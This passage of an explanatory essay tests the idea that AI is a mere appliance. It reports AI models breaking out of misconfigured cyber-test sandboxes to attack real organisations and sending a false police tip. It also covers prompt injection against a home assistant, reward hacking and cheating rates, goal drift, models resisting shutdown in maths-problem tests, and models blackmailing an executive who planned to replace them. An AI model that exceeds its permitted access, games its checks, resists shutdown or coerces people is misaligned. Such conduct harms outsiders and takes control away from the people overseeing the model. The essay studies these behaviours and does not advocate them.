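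Kaplan's explanation and the one based on goals are compatible. When a dishwasher floods a kitchen, the repairer can blame the seal without denying that water was pressing on it. Kaplan denies that these programs have independent goals, and the agents did get their goal from the test. The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Competent engineers can solve the problem by building a better test environment if the environment was the whole problem, but if the models also push against whatever confines them, developers have to change the models too, because some enclosures will always have gaps.

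### When the enclosure is already open

A simple configuration mistake let Claude models out of their enclosure during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the misconfigured exercises gave them access.

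Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames the models' biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

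In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. To find out whether the model had mistaken the internet for a simulation, Anthropic's researchers restarted it from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real had little effect on its actions until they were unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

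Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped as soon as it worked out that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

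Kaplan could point out that Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But Anthropic also ran several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The enclosure was the same, so the difference must come from the models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly noting in writing that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate in the real world could be lower.

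Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. The float in a dishwasher can't be misled this way, because it responds to the water itself and not to a description of it. Some safeguards for agents are more like the float, such as a firewall that blocks a connection whatever reason the agent gives. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions while they are happening, reliably caught these behaviours in its tests.

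On 9 October, Anthropic reported a larger group of milder incidents. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes the best known. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form as someone who might have information. The police later found that their system had marked the tip as spam.

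According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), other Claude models exploited basic coding flaws in websites and bypassed fee requirements. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", but switched off internet access for all internal testing until it could show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The police complained that the company had taken two months to find and report the false tip.

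Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI used the same word about its agents and pointed out that persistence also makes them useful for hard problems. The false tip seems to have a different cause. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. It is difficult to write complete instructions of this kind because a machine with no fixed job can be misused in so many ways.

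### Commands from strangers

An enclosure for an AI assistant also has to keep out other people's instructions. A dishwasher responds only to its buttons, or to an app with the owner's password. An assistant reads emails, documents and web pages that other people wrote, and it may treat text in them as an instruction. In 2025 Ben Nassi and colleagues demonstrated that hostile text could make Google's Gemini assistant turn off the lights in a home, open the window shutters and switch on the boiler. They had warned Google beforehand, and the company added protections.

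Those devices all worked as their makers intended. The boiler still had its thermostat and safety valve, which limit the damage a bad command can do. But a safety engineer who tests a boiler on its own assumes that the person switching it on is in the house or has the owner's permission. Once the boiler is connected to an assistant, that assumption no longer holds, though the boiler itself has not changed.

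### Who answers for the harm

Criminal law is a poor fit for these cases because it usually depends on what somebody knew. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to knowingly give the police a false report, but Geo News points out that the law refers to "a person". The security expert Marcus Hutchins notes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence in hacking is knowingly breaking into a system. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

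Product liability avoids this problem, which is an advantage of treating AI as an appliance. It generally requires the injured person to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, regardless of what anyone intended. If a toaster burns someone, the maker cannot shift responsibility to the toaster.

The European Union has written this approach into law. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Under the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A court can presume a defect if technical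 complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help people injured by a model whose workings even its maker cannot fully explain.

Suppose hostile text written by a stranger made a defective assistant overheat a boiler, which then flooded the owner's flat. The owner could claim against the assistant's maker, and the stranger's part in the damage would not reduce the maker's liability. The maker might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence the directive allows unless national law removes it. This defence would be hard to argue because researchers have already published this kind of attack.

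The directive would not have helped Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. It also covers only products that makers have put on the market or into service, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Unlike a dishwasher on a manufacturer's test bench, which cannot flood a stranger's house, an agent can do its worst damage before anybody sells it, and rules that begin with the sale do not cover that damage.

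In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a program used to help judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody sold it commercially. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

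That distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because the same design produces both what it says and what it does. It may be easier to apply to agents. When an agent runs a command that copies a company's private files, a court can treat the copying as something the product did, without deciding whether the text of the command also expressed an idea.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state claims that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is close to Kaplan's charge of negligence, and a court could decide whether the attack was foreseeable without deciding whether the agents had goals. The court would have to examine what people at OpenAI knew beforehand, including the notes that agents left in May and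 the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs should have led it to respond sooner.

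## Whether an AI system has aims of its own

One premise of the appliance argument is that the machine has no aims of its own, whereas a negligence claim does not depend on whether it has any. An engineer who is sure the machine has no aims can ignore a whole class of hazards, because such a machine will never search for a way past its safeguards.

### What "it wants something" can mean

People who say that a machine wants something may mean one of three things. The machine may feel a desire, as a thirsty person does. It may represent an outcome and use that representation to choose what to do, as a chess program scores positions and picks moves that lead to high-scoring ones. Or assuming that the machine has a goal may be the best way to predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

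Something can have an aim in one sense but not in another. A chess program represents a goal but presumably feels nothing. A young sunflower turns to follow the sun during the day, so people can predict its movements by assuming it seeks light, but it has no internal picture of the sun.

In his remark about the toaster, Andreessen denies that AI feels desires or has the drives of living things. Even if he is right, AI could still represent a goal or act as though it had one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) separates agency from experience by defining agency functionally, by how a system acts.

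Arguments about risk depend on behaviour. The break-in did the same damage to Hugging Face whether or not the agents felt anything. But how strongly a system must pursue its goal depends on the harm in question. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a scale that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. A system near the far end renovates the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

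A utility maximiser always takes whatever action best serves its goal. It has a reason to gather resources whatever the goal is, and predictions of human extinction rely on something like it. Grace points out that a machine can push towards an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple reflexes and so never looks for strange new ways of tidying. But smaller disasters don't require a utility maximiser, because an agent that keeps trying until it has finished one task can break into a company in the process.

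### Goals in animals and in programs

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that nearly all fears of AI domination confuse two meanings of "goal". In his account, evolved creatures have drives that they cannot bargain away, that stay the same across situations, and that belong to a self trying to survive. A program's goal is a narrow, short-sighted target that depends on context and includes no wish to go on existing. He says AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and will do nothing indefinitely if nobody asks them anything. He quotes Kaplan's view that even a superintelligent AI would just wait for input.

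Boudry applies the same distinction to deception, which in biology means sending false information for one's own benefit, consciously or not. A moth doesn't know that its wing patterns are misleading, but the genes behind them become more or less common depending on whether the patterns work, so the genes have a stake in the outcome. A language model in use has no such stake, because its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry therefore calls its false statements an appearance of deception, like a chatbot's declarations of love, though he accepts that the appearance can be worrying enough.

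Boudry also doubts that there is a single entity that could hold the goals. He cites Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, on products that combine dozens of models. Software starts each model for a brief job and then discards it, so no unified entity persists. But Boudry thinks that AI copying itself in the wild could eventually evolve real drives, and he would ban the release of such systems.

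Boudry's two kinds of goal, those supplied by evolution and those supplied by a programmer, do differ, and it would be a mistake to assume that a language model fears death just because animals do. But an AI system can also pursue targets that came from neither source. Nobody programmed the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked. Boudry's point about deception covers models in use, but during training a reply that fools the scorer changes what the model becomes. The fact that a model waits for input is only mildly reassuring, because people supply input all day and one instruction can start days of work. Some of Boudry's readers raised the Hugging Face case in reply, and one wrote that an AI could act against people without malice if it were very competent at pursuing a path.

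### The intentional stance

Boudry also comments on a dispute between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Krier criticised the group for assuming that advanced AI must be a unified entity with its own drives. The group replied that people inside AI companies routinely talk about models' motivations because it helps them predict what the models will do. Boudry objects that there are other ways to make sense of the models' behaviour.

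The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its designers built it for, which is how most people predict what a dishwasher will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

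*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the whole path of a falling stone, whereas someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and both predict well. The network inside AlphaGo is better described by a goal, because a mechanical description of it is a vast list of numbers that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

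A language model resembles AlphaGo in this respect. The design stance is of limited use because nobody assigned functions to the model's parameters, and the physical stance would require billions of calculations. That leaves the intentional stance, at least for agents working on a task.

Philosophers disagree about whether a successful prediction of this kind shows that the desire is real. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view people have them, apples don't, and language models may. One piece of evidence is that models can use new names to refer to things, which is easier to explain if they intend to do so. Boudry would presumably reject interpretationism. We don't have to settle this disagreement to predict whether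 an agent will look for a gap in its sandbox.

### Testing for a goal by watching

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, by how it reacts to each input, or as an agent, by the goal it pursues. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how probable each description is.

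Suppose a machine is crossing a room towards its charging dock. Somebody puts a chair in the way, and the machine goes round it and continues to the dock. Before seeing this, the observer gave a probability of 0.1 that the machine was an agent. An agent heading for the dock would take such a detour perhaps half the time, so the likelihood is 0.5. Few sets of simple reactions would produce that path, so the likelihood for a device is 0.01. The new probability that it is an agent is

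(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85.

A second, independent detour would raise the probability above 0.99. But the result depends heavily on how well the observer knows what devices can do. Many robot vacuums turn whenever they bump into something. If this made the detour 20 per cent likely for a device, the probability after one detour would be only about 0.22.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, starting from even odds that it was an agent or a device. The devices they considered choose each move from the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. They also classed it as a device when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might say it was avoiding them. When it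 went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It could also change goals halfway and count as an agent, provided that it did so rarely.

A dishwasher is clearly a device by this method. A short list of timings and switch settings predicts everything it does, and adding "it wants clean plates" doesn't improve the prediction. A coding agent, by contrast, might be given a program to repair. When a library it needs won't install, it tries an older version, and when that fails, it writes the missing part itself. A list of reactions that predicted all this would be enormous, but the short description "it is trying to get the program to work" also predicts it.

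### Testing for a goal by changing the consequences

Someone who only observes a system may mistake luck for an aim. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, for example, looks ideally placed to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against the earlier method, and proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider.

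Their simplest example is a mouse between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 chance of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the other. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, choosing left gives the 0.7 chance instead. A mouse that wants the cheese and learns about the change will start choosing left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not change.

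The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They class most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because these programs would need retraining before they adapted. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

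Like the thermostat, a dishwasher does not adapt when its actions stop having their usual effect. If someone rewires its heater to chill the water, it will still run the heating step, though its engineers would redesign it. By contrast, if someone alters a coding agent's computer so that the usual command for moving a file deletes the file instead, the agent sees that the file is gone, works out why, restores it from a backup and uses another command. The model adapts within a single run, without retraining, because the agent loop gives it the result of each action.

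The test can also show which consequences guide a system's actions. In Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, an agent acting to avoid harm to outsiders would have responded much sooner to signs that the internet was real.

### Where the goal is kept

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business at the University of Sydney, made a different objection in August 2026. They hold that an AI agent's goal sits outside the model. A person writes the goal down, and the agent acts only while ordinary software keeps sending it back to the model along with the latest results.

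This account of the parts is accurate, since the model that ordered the groceries only continued a text. But people near a machine have to deal with what the whole system does. A thermostat's target is a position on a dial, and a guided missile's target may be a few numbers in a file. Removing the file would make the missile harmless, but with the file in place, the missile endangers anyone in the building at those coordinates.

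Kenton and colleagues give a more exact example, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to predict accurately. The actor aims only to follow the critic's advice. Together, the two parts try to influence the world and the system's reward, but an analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either.

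Where an AI system's goal is kept matters to anyone who wants to change it. If the goal were only in the written instructions, editing them would be enough. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated investment fund. A model traded for 15 steps under instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, and it traded for 10 more steps while receiving simulated messages urging it to favour profit. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of the same Claude model that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

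Riemer and Peter could answer that the old goal survived in the record of earlier trades, which is also outside the model. That seems right, but the person who edited the instructions had still lost control of the goal.

There is also evidence that a model internally represents a goal it has been given. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a target square on a grid. They trained small programs, known as probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. With these probes, they recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the target's, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with what the probes found. So, at least during the task, this model represented a goal as a chess program does.

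In the same experiment, the model also showed a tendency that nobody had asked for. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Perhaps the model had acquired a habit of collecting keys because they are so often worth having in the text it learned from.

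### How training instils an aim nobody wrote down

Reinforcement learning can produce much stronger leanings through specification gaming, often called reward hacking, where a system scores well on a task's stated measure in a way that defeats the task's purpose. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a model can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless developers design its training tasks carefully.

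A developer might ask an AI system to write a program that determines whether a year is a leap year, then check it automatically on three years: 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2100 (no). The developer wants a program that is correct for every year, but one that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year also passes all three checks, and it will be wrong about 2028. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming tasks where agents can cheat like this or by editing the file that contains the tests. They found that another language model was very good at spotting the clear cases, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

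Now suppose the task is hard enough that honest attempts pass one time in five, while copying the expected answers into the program always passes. At first the model copies in only 1 attempt out of 100. As a simplification, let each round of training multiply the odds of each approach by its average score. Copying then gains on honest work by a factor of five per round:

| Round | Odds of copying to honest work | Share of attempts that copy |
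|---|---|---|
| start | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 : 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 : 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 : 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 : 99 | 86% |

The developer's measure had a gap, and training strengthened whatever behavior exploited it, although nobody had told the model to find out what the checker looks for. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* describes the outcome as a mismatch between the objective stated in the user's prompt and the tendencies that drive the model's behavior, which training selected for scoring well.

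There is evidence that a model that learns to exploit one checker can carry the habit over to other tasks, which makes it more than a minor defect. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment with nearly 9,000 artificial tasks. After the researchers trained a model to exploit the scoring on tasks where cheating did little harm, it also cheated much more often on tasks where the harm was serious.

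An AI system can also do the wrong thing without misunderstanding what its users want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked them about it, they disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it. A badly specified appliance also does the wrong thing, but unlike these models, it can't describe what it should have done.

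### How often models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results from 25 scenarios in which agents could cheat. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (the lowest), 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

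Such a wide spread suggests that training language models doesn't inevitably make them cheat, and that developers can do a lot to prevent it. An earlier test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), supports this. It gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good answers.

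Even the lowest cheating rate Gray Swan found may matter in practice. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with fifty chances a day would cheat on about one day in three. Ordinary work may present fewer or weaker incentives to cheat than a test designed to include them.

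In tests of hacking skill by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), all five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. It had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss cases. When the institute later questioned the models, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, whereas the models METR questioned in 2025 had disavowed such behaviour.

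All these tests measure what a model does within a single task. They are good evidence that some models will pursue a score against their users' wishes during that task, but they do not measure whether a model carries any aim from one task to the next, which the extinction arguments on Grace's scale would require.

### How steadily models pursue a goal

A system might fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

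(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gave slightly different readings each time. If random choices build a tower 15 centimetres high, a model using all its skill would reach 17, and it actually reaches 16.5, its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The estimate of full skill came from testing each skill separately. The models measured blocks repeatedly when measuring was the whole job, but took fewer readings when it was only the first step. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took a single reading.

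Most of the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, so goal-directedness seems to depend on the model and not just on the task. The study covers only goals given in the prompt and would not detect an aim that a model had acquired in training. For example, a model that had learned to keep its answers short might score badly because it was pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the prompt.

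An AI agent that pursues a goal may not keep to it over a long job. Arike and colleagues, who devised the investment simulation, reported in their *Technical Report* (2025) that every agent tended to drift from its goal over long runs and under pressure. Menon and colleagues found that most newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, but many drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Some recognised the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, yet failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all the takeover experiments.

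Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent direction. They gave models the same questions many times and divided the errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance, the scatter between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Bigger models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

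This is the best experimental support for Boudry's view that AI goals are fragile and depend on context. But the researchers measured whether results were consistent, and a system can fail in varied ways while pursuing the same aim throughout. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying different routes to the same information. Still, their focus on the scorer grew out of a single test, and nobody has shown that it outlasted the test.

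Menon and colleagues point out that goal drift currently offers some protection, since an agent that can't hold on to a goal can't carry out a long deception. But customers who want agents to finish longer jobs are paying developers to get rid of drift. An agent that keeps to its task despite distractions may also be harder to redirect when its owner changes their mind.

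## Switching it off

The appliance argument assumes that AI is as easy to stop as a dishwasher. A dishwasher stops when its owner unplugs it. Nothing in the machine represents the plug, so its programme can't respond to somebody reaching for it. It exists in one place, and no copy of it keeps running elsewhere. Little depends on it, since the household can wash up by hand.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

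The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program it to do these things. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so one that aims to play good chess has a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily.

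Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. In the Future of Life Institute's retelling, the robot disables its own off switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Both examples illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The robot doesn't have to fear death, but it does have to pursue a goal, and the argument also depends on several other assumptions:

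1. The machine can affect its own switch, and takes this into account when it plans. The website of a Utrecht University project, Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches, so extra computing power would never lead it to a plan beyond the board. This is right about chess programs, but an agent that can run commands on its own computer has more options.
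2. Stopping counts as failure. Human Progress replies that the thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism, and that designers can give it conditional goals under outside control. A robot told to fetch coffee unless somebody stops it has not failed when somebody does. The difficulty is in building this reliably. One early attempt, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) report, could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.
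3. No other goal outweighs finishing the job. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody can infer resistance from one goal without knowing the others and their weights.
4. A request to stop makes no difference to what the machine prefers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares his dog, which would rather eat something unmentionable it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks.
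5. Resistance is worth the cost. Disabling a switch can't raise the chance of success by more than the chance that somebody would have used it. If that chance is one in a thousand, even a slight delay could make tampering a bad plan. Once somebody has announced a shutdown, the possible gain is much larger.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI would resist shutdown even while causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This claim requires a stronger assumption than one about smaller harms, because a catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people, while a machine could do a lot of damage on a smaller scale without defeating its own goal.

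The argument doesn't apply to the machines these objections describe, so it matters whether training produces machines of that kind. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved that if training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have done well during it, the resulting model is likely to resist being switched off in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right that models carry lessons over to new cases, but they also carry over bad ones, as the models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks did.

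### A game with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues studied when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Their off-switch game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but may be unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

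Suppose a kitchen robot is about to put its owner's favourite pan in the dishwasher. Let *U* be the value of this to the owner. The robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the pan is dishwasher-safe, which makes *U* = +10, and a 0.2 chance that the dishwasher will ruin it, which makes *U* = −20. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows the pan will allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero:

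E[max(*U*, 0)] = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving its off switch working, because the owner's decision about whether to use it gives the robot information it didn't have. If the owner always judges correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is. But owners make mistakes, and these matter more when the robot is confident.

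| What the robot believes | How often the owner is wrong | Acting | Switching itself off | Letting the owner decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2 | never | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| the same | one time in ten | 4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| +10 for certain | never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, the robot has nothing to learn from the owner, who can only stop it by mistake. A machine that is sure of its goal therefore has a reason to bypass its off switch whenever it expects people to misuse it. High confidence short of certainty has a similar effect. With the beliefs in the first row, waiting is better if the owner is wrong less than one time in three. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the pan is safe, waiting is better only if the owner is wrong less than about one time in fifty.

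A robot can be right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot works out the 10 and the 9 from its own beliefs, so if it is certain and mistaken, the pan is ruined and the owner has no chance to prevent it.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which plans to propose. In simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot less useful, and the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the owner is also the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the pan elsewhere might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)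 extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

Thorstad uses the game to answer Thornley, arguing that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would end badly. This holds for a machine that values what people want and is unsure it has judged that correctly, but not for one that aims only at a test score, since the request gives it no relevant information. Today's language models aren't built to do this calculation, so finding out how they respond takes experiments.

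### The maths problems

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known experiments in September 2025. According to Thorstad, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, each model was told in a message that its next request would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

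Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. According to Thorstad, this cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording.

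The position of the instruction probably explains the difference. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law deals with stopping dangerous machines, Perez (2026) notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank a user's message. An off switch that depends on where an instruction is written is much less reliable than unplugging an appliance.

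Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation than a wish to survive: the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. In a similar test, the team made the priority clear and explained how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. They still complied when the message added that a newer model would replace them. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

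That last result is strong evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, since such a wish would not disappear once the sums were done. But it fits the coffee argument well, because a robot that has delivered the coffee no longer needs to stay on. Palisade favours a similar explanation, according to Live Science, which is that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. The DeepMind result is still good news, because people can correct a conflict between instructions if they notice it. An aim that a model had acquired in training, and that no instruction mentioned, would be harder to deal with.

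In another experiment, Anthropic let models in a simulated company discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. According to Perez, five models from different developers blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. But he also cites a test built from realistic, harmless situations, where resisting shutdown was among the least common failings, at about 16 per cent. He concludes that such behaviour is possible but does not claim that it is common.

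### Later tests

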